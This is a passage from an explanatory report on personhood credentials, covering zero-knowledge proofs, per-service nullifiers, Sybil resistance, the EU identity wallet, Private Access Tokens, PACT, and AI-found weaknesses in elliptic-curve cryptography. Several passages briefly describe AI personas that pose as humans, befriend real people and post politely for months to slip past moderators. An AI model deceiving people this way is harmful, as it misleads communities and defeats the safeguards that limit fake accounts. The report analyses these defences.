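The service sees the issuer's public key, the attribute and its value, the details of the visit and the time. The licence's signature, the device key and the expiry time stay hidden, because each would help to track or identify the holder.

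To build the proof, the software converts the checks into a series of additions and multiplications that ends in zero only if every check succeeds. The phone commits to its private inputs, mixed with random padding, and then answers random tests of the calculation. A phone that had cheated would almost certainly fail a test, and the padding keeps its answers from revealing the inputs.

An earlier system that proved possession of an ordinary signed certificate took between 61 and 160 seconds and needed a set of parameters that every issuer and service had to trust. Frigo and shelat's system needs no such parameters. On a Pixel 6 Pro, a phone from 2021, it created the proof in 1.17 seconds and checked it in 0.68 seconds.

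The licence format accounts for much of that time. Proving possession of an ECDSA signature took the phone only about 80 milliseconds, and the slowest step was hashing a file of up to 2,231 bytes. With a 183-byte credential the researchers designed, the phone needed 0.47 seconds. These proofs are still about 300 times the size of a BBS proof, and Lehmann warns that their complexity makes the software hard to secure, standardise and certify.

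The proofs also reveal slightly more than a personhood check needs. The issuer's key reveals which country or US state issued the ID. Porcelli notes that the published version always discloses at least one attribute, so Ana can't yet prove only that she holds a valid ID. Disclosing a harmless attribute that nearly every holder shares would be a reasonable substitute.

Google (2025) presented a method for cancelling lost credentials in which the issuer sorts the numbers of all cancelled credentials and signs each pair of neighbours. Suppose the cancelled numbers are 12, 40 and 77, and Ana's number is 53. Her phone proves that her number lies between the two numbers of a signed pair, without revealing her number or the pair. If her number were 40, it would not lie between the numbers of any signed pair, so her phone could not produce the proof. The issuer must know which number belongs to a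 lost phone, which is easier for a licensing office than for an issuer that deliberately keeps no such record.

### Who can link what

The table compares what the credential itself reveals in each design, assuming that holders use each copy or token only once, many holders share the same expiry date, and the issuer signs everyone's credentials with the same key.

| Design | Can services link a person's visits by comparing records? | Can a service and the issuer together identify the holder? | What the service learns |
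|---|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure with one reused signature | Yes | Yes | Issuer, disclosed attributes, signature, device key |
| Selective disclosure with single-use copies | No, unless the issuer has tampered with the copies and shared a tracing key | Yes | Issuer, disclosed attributes, a signature and device key used once |
| Blind-signed tokens | No | No, though timing may allow a guess | Issuer |
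| BBS and similar signatures | No | No | Usually the issuer, plus any disclosed attributes |
| Zero-knowledge proofs over ordinary ECDSA signatures | No | No | Issuer, at least one attribute |

These designs only stop the credential from identifying people who have not given their names, so none of them keeps the holder's name secret when a service asks for it.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, points out that a site able to learn which issuers a visitor can use could treat the combination as a fingerprint. Someone with tokens from a regional bank, a university and a small VPN company might be the only such person on the site. A further zero-knowledge proof can hide the issuer, revealing only that the service trusts it. But if one of the trusted issuers starts approving bots, the service can't easily tell which. Mozilla suggests that browsers submit encrypted reports, which would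 let a service score each issuer without learning who used it.

The last three designs prevent linking so well that a service can't tell whether two proofs came from the same person. It therefore can't refuse a second account without a nullifier or some other limit. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, show that a system can both resist Sybil attacks and keep a person's activities in different places unlinkable. They define an ideal system that does both, then give efficient constructions that achieve it. However, the ideal system is a mathematical model, which may not capture everything about the phones and networks people use.

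### What no credential hides

The forum sees Ana's network address when she sends her proof. If she visits a dating site from the same address an hour later, the two sites can link the visits without looking at the credential. Her internet provider can also see that she contacted an issuer, which suggests that she holds a credential. Porcelli's design relies on Tor to hide the address, but websites challenge Tor users more often than other users.

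Websites can also recognise the holder's device. Cloudflare says they have long told visitors apart by a fingerprint made up of the network address, the browser's description of itself and other technical details. Cookies, small files that a site stores in the browser, link the pages she visits after the proof, and the times when she comes and goes may also form a pattern.

Her writing can also identify her. If she uses the same unusual phrases on the forum and the dating site, or complains about the same bus route, a reader can guess that both accounts are hers. An unlinkable credential may make her less careful if she assumes that her accounts are unlinkable too.

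Mozilla argues that anonymous tokens could still improve privacy overall. Many sites demand an email address or block VPNs because they cannot otherwise tell human visitors from bots, and a token would give them another way to do so. The argument seems plausible for sites whose main concern is abuse, but sites that also track people to sell advertising would have no reason to stop asking for email addresses or blocking VPNs.

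## Cryptographic proofs that limit each person to one account

When credentials are unlinkable, a service can count distinct people only if each proof comes with a nullifier, a code that stays the same each time a person returns to that service but looks random to everyone else.

### How a nullifier works

A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input and returns a number. The same key and input always give the same number, but nobody without the key can tell the results from random draws. To make a nullifier, Ana's phone uses as the key a secret that it generated itself. The input is the service's name and the current epoch, a fixed period such as a year:

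nullifier = F(secret, service, epoch)

One common function hashes the input to a number and raises that number to the power of the secret. Using the same small numbers as the Schnorr proof, Ana's secret is 7 and the result is the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose "forum, 2027" hashes to 3 and "dating site, 2027" hashes to 9.

1. In January Ana joins the forum. Her phone computes 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves 2. The forum doesn't find 2 on its list of used codes, so it opens an account and adds 2 to the list.
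2. In March she tries to open a second account. Her phone gets 2 again, and the forum refuses.
3. The same day she joins the dating site. Her phone computes 9⁷ = 4,782,969, which leaves 4. The dating site has not seen 4 before and lets her in.

Ben's secret is 6. Since 3⁶ = 729, which leaves a remainder of 16, his code at the forum is 16, and the forum counts him as a different person.

If the two services compare lists, one has a 2 and the other has a 4. To link the two numbers, they would have to notice that the same power turns 3 into 2 and 9 into 4. Anyone could try every secret with numbers this small, but real secrets have far too many possible values to try. The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption is that nobody can spot such a match. *OrionLink* (2026), a design for logging in to websites through an intermediary, relies on it for a closely related function.

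The forum must also be able to check that Ana didn't make up the code, so her phone's zero-knowledge proof also has to show that the code is the correct one for the secret tied to her credential.

The issuer must not learn the secret either, or it could compute Ana's code at every service. In *BioBind* (2026), a design that connects biometric enrolment to anonymous logins, the holder chooses the secret and gives the issuer only a hash of data that includes it. Computing the code from something the issuer already has, such as a tax number, would be simpler, but anyone could then try every tax number until one matched. *zk-X509* (2026) describes the same flaw in codes made from the public key of a digital certificate. Banks and government portals see that key in normal use, so each of them could compute the owner's codes and use them to track that person.

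### What goes into the function

If Ana's code didn't depend on the service's name, it would be the same everywhere and would work as a serial number. Porcelli finds this problem in MoLE, a draft protocol for credentials in browsers, whose nullifier depends only on the secret and the epoch. Such a credential either identifies its holder across sites or works at only one site per epoch.

Ana's phone also has to check that each site asks for a code under its own name. Otherwise, the dating site could ask under the forum's name, receive a 2, and use it to find her forum account.

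The calculation can also include the name of an action, which gives a code that works once. *BioBind* includes this option. The energy board could use the name of its solar farm consultation, so that each holder could send one letter about the farm. Each holder's code for the next consultation would be different, so the board couldn't tell that the same person had written both letters.

A service that wants to allow several accounts per person can add a counter i to the function, making it F(secret, service, epoch, i). The phone proves that i is between 1 and a limit k without revealing i. If k is 2, Ana can keep a work account and a private one, and the forum can't link them. A third attempt has to reuse a value of i, so it produces a code the forum has already received. *zk-X509* numbers a person's cryptocurrency wallets this way. A limit of two or three seems sensible for a social network,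 where many honest people keep a second account.

The epoch is harder to set. Suppose "forum, 2028" hashes to 18. Ana's new code is 18⁷, which leaves a remainder of 6, and the forum can't link it to her 2027 code, 2. Changing codes each year limits how long a service can track someone and stops a mistaken ban from lasting for life. But if Ana's 2027 account stays open, she can use the new code to open another, and after five years she could have five. To prevent this, the forum has to either close accounts that aren't renewed with a new code or leave out the epoch, which gives everyone a permanent code.

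### Barring someone without knowing who they are

Blocking Ana's code keeps her out of the forum only until the epoch ends, and she can return sooner if she has an unused counter or a credential from another issuer. The forum can also link all the posts from one account to each other, which is a drawback where people don't want their messages linked, such as in a staff channel for complaints about managers.

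Nymble, a system from 2007, let websites block abusive visitors who used Tor without identifying them. Each visitor received a series of tickets that the website couldn't link to each other. If a visitor vandalised a page, the website sent that visitor's ticket to a manager and got back a value that let it recognise the visitor's later tickets for the rest of the day. Earlier visits stayed anonymous. Users had to trust the two organisations running the system not to share records, because together they could identify people.

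Another 2007 scheme, by Patrick Tsang and colleagues, needed no manager. The website publishes codes from abusive visits, and each new visitor proves in zero knowledge that their own secret produced none of those codes. The proof gets longer as the list grows, a serious drawback for a popular site. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) uses a similar proof that a hidden identity is on a list of valid identities and not on a list of blocked ones.

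*Cryptographic Personas* (Thomas, Kempinski and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets people post under any number of unlinkable personas. If one persona breaks the rules, the community can stop its owner from posting anonymously at all, without learning who the owner is. The system does its slowest calculations earlier, in an offline phase, so that people don't have to wait when they send a message. The researchers built it into the messaging apps Signal and Slack and found it efficient enough to deploy. An operator who could acquire new credentials at will could still evade a ban, so all of these methods depend on credentials being scarce.

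### How many accounts one person can have

Porcelli gives a formula for the most identities a person can have at one service during one epoch. It is the sum of the limits set by all the issuers that the service accepts:

N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

Suppose the forum accepts credentials from the tax office and a bank, which each allow one account per person, and from a nonprofit, which allows three. Ana can open five accounts if she enrols with all of them. The forum can't tell that the accounts all belong to her, because each credential has a different secret and produces different codes.

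A campaigner who wants 1,000 personas on this forum needs at least 200 people, each enrolled with all three issuers. If the forum drops the nonprofit, the limit per person falls to two and the campaigner needs 500 people, but anyone who relied on the nonprofit can no longer take part. Under the original rules, the student who sent 7.7 million comments to the FCC could have sent only five, but two people could have supplied the seven invented journalists of the Iranian operation.

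The formula holds only if every accepted issuer is honest. If the nonprofit invents 10,000 people, the forum will admit them all. A forum that can see which issuer backs each proof may notice the surge and stop accepting that issuer, though this also removes the nonprofit's honest members.

The formula also assumes that each person has only one pseudonym at each issuer. In Porcelli's design, the person's wallet app generates a pseudonym, and the issuer counts the tokens it has given to that pseudonym. But the current specification for EU wallets lets people hold several pseudonyms at one organisation, delete them and make new ones. If the tax office allows one account per pseudonym and Ana makes twenty pseudonyms, she gets twenty accounts. Someone with two wallets would also be able to get extra accounts.

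Renting out credentials doesn't raise the total number of accounts allowed, since each person can sell only the accounts they were entitled to. Porcelli mentions technical deterrents, such as tokens that expose their owner after too many uses, but none is a standard.

### Why someone has to vouch

These proofs depend on issuers, which people who distrust governments and companies have long wanted to do without. Douceur's 2002 result shows why this is hard. If a network has no authority and tests newcomers by giving each a puzzle that uses up a computer's capacity, the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. Someone with a thousand times that participant's computing power can then solve a thousand puzzles and pass as a thousand participants.

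If the network tests newcomers one after another, even a weak computer can pass each test under a new name, so everyone has to take the test at the same time. Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much, because an attacker who gets enough false members accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

Douceur allowed that a system could prevent fake identities without a central authority if participants have equal resources and coordinate closely. These conditions are unrealistic for computers but less so for people meeting in person. Ford's pseudonym parties require everyone to attend in person at the same time, so even a rich attacker can attend only once. An attacker can still pay other people to attend. Someone also has to control entry, so the parties spread authority among many local organisers instead of removing it.

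Other decentralised schemes use friendships to detect fake accounts. They assume that honest people have many connections with one another but few with fake accounts, so software can find where connections between the two groups are sparse and exclude the fake accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026), a study of what fake identities cost, lists several such systems, including SybilGuard. But attackers can gather at the edges of a network, where honest people also have few connections, and *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites research showing that this defeats a whole class of these methods. Patient AI personas would also add connections between the two groups by befriending real people, as Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to do.

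SybilGuard's designers admitted that a central authority could easily control Sybil attacks by giving each human being one credential, according to Porcelli. They objected that no single body has the trust of everyone in the world, and that people don't want to hand over sensitive information. A service that accepts several issuers addresses the first objection but raises the limit on accounts per person. Unlinkable credentials partly address the second, though the issuer still sees whatever people show at enrolment.

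### Stopping one party from computing everyone's codes

Letting Ana's phone choose her secret protects her from the issuer, but if she loses the phone, a new one means a new secret and new codes, so she could open second accounts and escape old bans. The issuer also has to keep a record that she enrolled, so that it can refuse to treat her as a new person.

*SyRA* (2025) computes each user's key from a real-world identifier, such as a national ID number, and a secret held by the issuer. The same person always gets the same key, so the issuer doesn't need to keep a record of past users. The user's phone can then make one pseudonym for each service without contacting the issuer, and nobody can link the pseudonyms. The paper proves this in a demanding security model that covers protocols running alongside others.

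Anyone who has the issuer's secret and Ana's ID number can compute her key, and with it her pseudonym at every service. In *syra 0.2.0*, an outside programmer's implementation on docs.rs, the formula for a user's key contains only those two values and public constants. (That version is a faster variant that doesn't have a security proof yet.) *SyRA* therefore splits the secret among several issuers, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to produce a key. If that many collude, they can work out the pseudonyms of everyone whose ID number they know.

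A similar trick lets independent computers, called nodes, help compute a code without seeing its input. Suppose Ana's ID number hashes to 12, and two nodes hold 2 and 3 as shares of the secret key 5. The arithmetic is again modulo 23.

1. Ana's phone hides her number by raising it to a random power, 3. It gets 1,728, which leaves 3, and sends 3 to both nodes.
2. One node computes 3² = 9. The other computes 3³ = 27, which leaves 4.
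3. The phone multiplies the answers to get 36, which leaves 13. It removes the disguise by raising 13 to the power 4, which leaves 18.

The result equals 12⁵, the code that someone with the whole key would have computed. The disguise cancels out because raising a number to the power 3 and then 4 is the same as raising it to the power 12, and powers here repeat every 11 steps, so the number is unchanged. Neither node received the input 12 or the code 18, and neither holds the whole key.

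In *Proof-of-Uniqueness*, Vozda, Peresini and colleagues (2026) built a prototype registry on this principle, with three nodes and a blockchain that rejects repeated codes. Building a proof took about 65 seconds on one thread of a desktop computer, which is slow for someone joining a forum on a phone. The registry gives each person a single global code linked to a cryptocurrency wallet. This prevents double enrolment but doesn't by itself provide a separate pseudonym for each service.

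The researchers point out that the registry doesn't protect holders from an issuer that uses its own records to find their codes. A tax office knows Ana's number, so it could sign itself a credential in her name, send the hidden number to the nodes and read off her code. The nodes can't refuse, because they receive only a properly authorised request.

If several issuers used the same identifiers and nodes, the forum could hold Ana to one account instead of five. Vozda and colleagues say this works only if each person has one stable number and the issuers coordinate. It would fail for someone with two nationalities and a number from each country.

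Choudhuri and colleagues still rely on trusted authorities to certify that people are unique, but add a second kind of credential, which people issue to each other to record real relationships. A forum could use these credentials as evidence of reputation, to treat a ten-year member differently from someone whose valid credential appeared yesterday. *SyRA*, the registry and this framework all spread or limit the power of whoever vouches for people, but they still need someone to check people at enrolment.

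### Whether AI can break the cryptography

Adler and colleagues assumed in 2024 that AI couldn't break strong cryptography. By December 2026, that assumption was no longer safe for all the cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December, US security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, though with no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

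Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update can't fix them. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms but said that the US post-quantum standards were not among them. They also moved the deadline for changing their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

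Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. ECDSA and many other schemes are built on elliptic curves. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, relies partly on a list of methods that the NSA wants operators to look for, which covers almost every curve except two larger ones. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, interprets it similarly in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). He also takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring.

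Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already asked for the larger curve P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. This is a good objection to reading much into the list, but it doesn't explain why the NSA now accepts a transitional method that, according to Valsorda, it had always advised against. Valsorda's reading therefore seems more likely, though nobody outside the companies and governments involved can confirm it.

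If it is right, personhood credentials are badly exposed. Many digital driving licences use ECDSA on P-256, one of the suspect curves. BBS signatures and *SyRA* use pairing-based cryptography, which is also on the NSA's list. An attacker who derived a licensing office's private key from its public key could sign licences for any number of invented people, and the formula for accounts per person would fail even if every issuer were honest. Valsorda suggests that the attack may still be expensive, but issuers' keys would be among the first worth attacking, because a single key is enough to create unlimited fake people.

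### Forging new people and unmasking old users

Forgery does no harm until the attack exists, and an issuer can stop it by changing its key and giving everyone new credentials, though this would be a large and expensive job for a national ID system.

Unmasking is worse, because an attacker can collect data now and analyse it later, and changing keys doesn't protect messages already collected. *QADR* (2025), a protocol for reporting data anonymously, guards against an attacker who stores every message and later uses a quantum computer to link people to what they sent.

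Some designs, including blind-signed tokens, hold up well against unmasking by a quantum computer. *Quantum Disruption* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a common family of short zero-knowledge proofs that use pairings. A quantum computer could make a service accept false proofs, but the holder's data would often stay hidden. *Enhanced Anonymous Credentials for E-Voting Systems* (2025) deliberately protects the secrecy of votes against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but assumes that anyone cheating during the election has only the computers available at the time.

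Nullifiers are the weak point. In the example, an attacker who can solve 3ˢ = 2 learns that Ana's secret is 7, and can then compute 9⁷ to get 4 and find her account on the dating site. If the issuer has published a list of public keys, the attacker can also compute 2⁷ to get 13 and find her entry. An issuer that recorded whose key it was could then supply her name.

A nullifier can instead be a hash of the secret and the service's name, which an attack on elliptic curves wouldn't help to break. But no nullifier made from one fixed secret can be safe from an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could try every possible secret until one produced the nullifiers used at two services. Being able to count people therefore means giving up some long-term privacy, although no known attack, with or without a quantum computer, comes close to trying every possible value of a long enough secret.

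| Part of the system | What an attacker would have to break | Could the attacker invent new people? | Could the attacker unmask past users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-signed RSA tokens | Factoring | Yes, until the issuer changes its key | No |
| BBS credential and proof | Elliptic curves with pairings | Yes, until the issuer changes its key | No, unless a nullifier came with the proof |
| Zero-knowledge proof over an ECDSA-signed ID | The issuer's elliptic curve | Yes, until the issuer changes its key | No, unless a nullifier came with the proof |
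| Nullifier made with powers on an elliptic curve | The curve | Not by itself | Yes, by linking accounts at different services |
| Nullifier made with a hash function | The hash function | Not by itself | Not with any known method |

### Whether post-quantum credentials are ready

The United States already has standards for ordinary post-quantum signatures. After the disclosures, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it remained confident in these standards and urged organisations to switch to them faster. Anonymous credentials are much less ready. Even the BBS specification, which offers no protection against quantum forgery, was still a draft in January 2026, according to the references in *Tight Security for BBS Signatures* (2026).

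*Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a research design that lets each member of a group log in anonymously up to k times. The paper describes it as the first lattice-based scheme of its kind that can also add and remove members. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and problems about them underlie much post-quantum cryptography. *PCC* (2026), another post-quantum credential design, has a security proof, but the proof assumes that the design's components are secure and doesn't cover the settings the researchers used to measure its speed.

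Alternatively, the issuer could sign with a standard post-quantum signature, and the phone could prove possession of that signature with hash-based proofs, as Frigo and shelat's system does for ECDSA. *Quantum Disruption* notes that hash-based proofs rely only on hash functions but are larger. The secure chips in phones would also have to change, since they sign with the older methods.

Post-quantum schemes aren't necessarily safe from AI either. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In November the company published a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the efficient kind that the US standards use. An independent panel found in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking the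 standards this way would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach, but the panel expects the method to improve. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems so that operators can replace any one scheme quickly. A credential could carry two signatures, so that a forger would have to break both. A nullifier could mix the outputs of two functions with independent secrets, so that nobody could link the codes unless both functions failed. Replacing a nullifier function is harder, because everyone's code changes at once and the service loses its record of who has already signed up and whom it has banned. The end of an epoch is a good time to do it, since everyone's code changes then anyway.

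## What wallets, phones and browsers have built so far

The European Union, Apple and the main browser companies have each built or designed part of a personhood credential. By December 2026 none had released one that both hides its holder's identity and limits each person to one account, although cryptographers know how to do both.

### The EU's digital identity wallet

A 2024 law requires every EU state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet, a phone app that stores official documents and presents them to services. The wallet must be free and voluntary. Its main purpose is to cut paperwork, for example when someone opens a bank account in another country, rather than to stop bots. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Romania by the end of the year* (2026) illustrates the paperwork problem with a person who had 314 online accounts.

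The EU's digital identity wallet contains most of what a personhood credential needs. At its core is a signed file of identity details, called person identification data (PID), which must be unique to one person within each state, so the state has already done the deduplication. Porcelli cites a 2025 discussion paper in which the European Commission accepted that proof of holding a PID would be enough to show that a user is human, provided a limit prevented people from reusing it.

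EU member states must offer the wallet by 24 December 2026, and most will miss the deadline. A year before the deadline, the Netherlands already expected to be late and Bulgaria had not started work on a state wallet (Biometric Update, *Will the EUDI Wallet be ready in 2026?*). In January 2026 the identity company Signicat judged that 12 of the 27 states were on track (quoted in Biometric Update, *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*). By mid-September only three had delivered a wallet (Euronews, *EU digital wallet*, 2026). Romania is probably one of them, since it launched its ROWallet at the start of that month (Liang, *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*, 2026).

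In early December, Latvian official Gatis Ozols said that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Latvia expects to launch its wallet in the first half of 2027. Ozols may have meant that the apps already released are not yet certified, because the Commission was still working on the requirements. States and the Commission have also argued over the technical rules. At a meeting in May, Germany, France, Spain, Poland and others found "fundamental problems" in a draft that the Commission seems to have shown them only then, Euractiv reported.

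### Privacy features that are switched off

The law is strict about tracking. Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026), in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet*, quote its rule that whoever issues a document must not obtain data that allows "transactions or user behaviour to be tracked, linked or correlated". The wallet must also support techniques that ensure unlinkability. (The law said "unlikeability" until a correction in April 2025.)

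In 2024 a group of cryptographers, including Lehmann, told the Commission in *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity's ARF* that its design fell short of these requirements. They wrote that the design relied on cryptography not created for this purpose, saw no way to fix it, and called for a larger redesign. Their main complaint, which Lehmann still makes, is that the issuer can help a service trace the wallet's single-use copies.

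The Commission responded by adding zero-knowledge proofs as an option. In early 2026 it published two specifications, one based on Frigo and shelat's system and the other on signatures designed for repeated proofs. The cryptographers may have overstated the need for a redesign, since Frigo and shelat's proofs work with the signatures that the wallet already uses.

However, the Commission's model app doesn't enable Frigo and shelat's proofs, according to Porcelli, who checked the Commission's software up to October 2026. The code library for Android wallets includes the proofs, with instructions for showing an ID in person, and a state could enable them in its own app. In September, digital rights groups warned that the safeguards weren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

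From 24 December, services will also have to register before they can request any information from a wallet. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, considers registration essential because it helps to separate services that need a user's legal identity from those that don't. But even a forum run by volunteers would have to register just to learn that a visitor is a person.

### The missing limit per person

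Wallets must be able to create a separate pseudonym for each service, but the current design doesn't limit how many pseudonyms a person can have with one service. The Commission has discussed such a limit in a series of papers known as "Topic E", partly as a defence against troll farms, according to Porcelli.

The obstacle is that the current concept makes pseudonyms with WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys. A phone using WebAuthn makes a new random key for each account, so a service can't tell whether two keys belong to the same person. A nullifier would avoid this. In the September 2026 version of its paper, the Commission kept the limit per person as a requirement and called it necessary in the long run. It also accepted that nobody can enforce a limit as long as users can delete a pseudonym and get another.

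*A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat, 2025) treats stopping troll bots as a possible secondary goal for such pseudonyms. It describes account recovery after losing a phone as a more immediate benefit. Both goals need a pseudonym that stays the same when its owner changes phones, so someone else must be able to recreate it. *SyRA* splits that ability among several issuers, but no EU wallet does so.

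People have reason to worry about who would hold that power. In 2024 the German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *EUDI Wallet* that draft rules contained a backdoor that would let law enforcement trace every pseudonym to a real person. The Commission removed the rules from its public repository and said it would develop them further with national experts before republishing them. The AEPD later called linking pseudonyms to real identities a significant concern. It wants pseudonyms to be the default, with services receiving identity details only when they need them.

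### The EU's age-verification app

The EU's nearest working model of anonymous tokens drawn from an ID is an app for proving age. It works in three steps.

1. Ana proves her age once to a dedicated provider.
2. The provider sends her app a batch of signed statements that she is over 18.
3. When a website asks for her age, the app presents one of them. The site checks the signature against a list of trusted providers.

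The site doesn't have to register or contact the provider. The app can show each statement once and then discard it. With the specification's preferred method, the app proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid statement and can reuse that statement until it expires. In April 2026 the Commission urged states to make the app available by the end of the year.

The app differs from a personhood credential in two ways. The provider sees every statement it signs, so without a zero-knowledge proof the app has the same weakness as the wallet's single-use copies. A blind signature would prevent this. The app also doesn't limit each person to one account per site. An adult could use a hundred statements to open a hundred accounts there, because nothing in the statements shows they came from one person.

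Even so, the app is a precedent for the EU accepting a system in which one body checks an ID and thousands of unregistered websites then rely on anonymous proofs. It may also create demand, because the Commission's president was considering a law in 2026 to restrict social media by age, and Euractiv expected wallets to be central to any such plan.

### Apple's Private Access Tokens

Since 2022, iPhones and Macs have been able to skip some CAPTCHAs by presenting a Private Access Token. Apple confirms that the device is genuine, and a separate issuer blind-signs a limited batch of tokens.

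The tokens are evidence of a device, not a person, so someone with ten iPhones gets ten allowances, though buying a thousand phones is expensive. Mozilla objects that a device only qualifies if its manufacturer keeps control of it, so widespread use of the tokens could tie access to the web to expensive hardware from a few companies. Apple also can't easily let others vouch for users, because the party that vouches for a user and the issuer can track that user if they collude. In an open system, one company could be both.

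Google had proposed a more intrusive system, Web Environment Integrity, which it abandoned in 2023. It would have told websites which browser, operating system and device a visitor was using. Mozilla argues that if sites had then admitted only approved browsers, building a new browser would have become virtually impossible.

### PACT

In June 2026 Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft announced an alternative called Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* argues that bots do harm because they operate at scale, so a site that can keep each visitor within a reasonable limit doesn't need to know who the visitor is, or even that the visitor is human. The limit works only if new identities are hard to get, so PACT ties the limit to something scarce that the user already has, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an account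 in good standing.

Suppose Ana pays for a VPN and wants to read a news site.

1. The VPN company acts as an anchor, an organisation that vouches for its own users. It gives her browser a batch of endorsements, which are unlinkable tokens.
2. At the news site, the browser gives one endorsement to a moderator, usually the site itself. The moderator learns that the endorsement came from an anchor it trusts, but not which one.
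3. The moderator returns a credential containing a hidden balance, which determines how much access she has.
4. Whenever the browser presents the credential, the moderator can check that the balance is high enough, then raise or lower it according to her behaviour. It never sees the balance and can't link her visits.
5. If she abuses the site, the moderator can refuse to return an updated credential.

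With ordinary Privacy Pass tokens, a site couldn't adjust her access in this way.

PACT relies on scarce accounts rather than certified people because many organisations can offer such accounts, so it doesn't have to depend on a government or a phone maker. This makes it a much weaker defence against impersonation. If Ana also has a phone contract and two old email accounts, she may be able to get four credentials at the same site.

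The moderator also has to give every newcomer the same starting access, because giving subscribers more than email users would reveal who had a subscription. Mozilla accepts that this means setting the starting level to suit the weakest anchor. An attacker can therefore choose whichever anchor is easiest to obtain. If the student who sent 7.7 million comments to the FCC had needed a new credential for each one, the campaign would have cost $38.5 million using VPN subscriptions at $5 each. If the FCC had also accepted endorsements from free email providers, the student could have maintained email accounts instead of paying for subscriptions.

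### Gatekeeping and token farming

PACT could bring back the gatekeeping it is meant to avoid, even if nobody decides to make tokens compulsory. If visitors with tokens cause less trouble, each site has a reason to challenge everyone else a little more. People without an endorsement could eventually lose access to much of the web. This would affect users of Tor and unusual browsers, as well as archives and researchers whose software has no subscription or phone number.

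Mozilla's design has some protection against this. A visitor without endorsements can still solve a CAPTCHA or log in, so in theory nobody is worse off than today. Each site chooses its moderator and each moderator chooses its anchors, so a new anchor doesn't need permission from a dominant company.

The first protection looks fragile. Mozilla says that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than humans, so sites have a good reason to stop accepting them. The second depends on sites being willing to try unfamiliar anchors. Mozilla admits that sites without good information would probably stick to conservative choices, which could create a new form of gatekeeping. It hopes encrypted reports on each anchor would help.

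The other danger is token farming, in which people collect endorsements on many accounts and sell them. Giving endorsements only to genuine devices would help, but it would return control to the hardware makers. Mozilla wants anchors to make endorsements hard to accumulate, and moderators could cut off credentials used for abuse. This should work reasonably well against spam, which is easy to notice. It would do little against an AI persona that posts politely for months, because the moderator would see no reason to lower its balance.

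The design is also unfinished. Draft protocols appeared in July 2026 at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. The nullifier in one of them, MoLE, leaves out the site's name. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) also identified this flaw in July and proposed a version that includes the name.

### The Clear Human Web

Porcelli's Clear Human Web combines the EU's certified identities with Privacy Pass tokens. Most of the parts already exist. Member states issue the certified identity, known as the PID, and a finished standard lets a token issuer request proof that someone holds one without receiving any personal details. Chrome can pass such requests to a wallet, and Cloudflare and Apple already use Privacy Pass. Only the token issuer would have to register, for the same reason as in the age-verification app.

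Each participating website sits behind a program called a gate. Once Ana has tokens, her browser gives the gate one, and the gate lets her read freely for a set period, within a speed limit. The site's publisher gets a similar blind-signed badge for its domain name, which shows readers that a person vouched for the site but not that a person wrote the articles.

This would make it harder for undeclared programs to read sites in bulk, but it doesn't yet limit how many accounts a person can open. Suppose an issuer gives each person 300 tokens a month, enough for ten visits a day. If a forum accepted each token as proof of a new person, one person could open 300 accounts a month. Porcelli's formula for the maximum number of identities a person can have at one service is a count of visits.

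Giving a user one token a month wouldn't solve the problem, because she would have to either use it at only one site or reuse it at every site, which would let the sites link her visits. A nullifier would avoid both outcomes, and Porcelli accepts that comments, edits and votes need a pseudonym for each site.

Stored tokens also aren't tied to a particular site, so a dishonest site could take the token Ana has just spent and use it to enter another site. A popular site could do this with thousands of visitors' tokens to get bots into other sites, using up part of each visitor's allowance there. Tokens made for one site would prevent this, but Ana's browser would have to collect one during her first visit to each site, and the timing could help identify her.

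Porcelli describes three improvements that would produce a full personhood credential:

- The wallet would limit each person to one pseudonym at the issuer and show each copy of the PID only once.
- The wallet would prove in zero knowledge that it holds a PID, without disclosing any attribute.
- That proof would include a separate pseudonym for each site and period, and the browser would connect through Tor.

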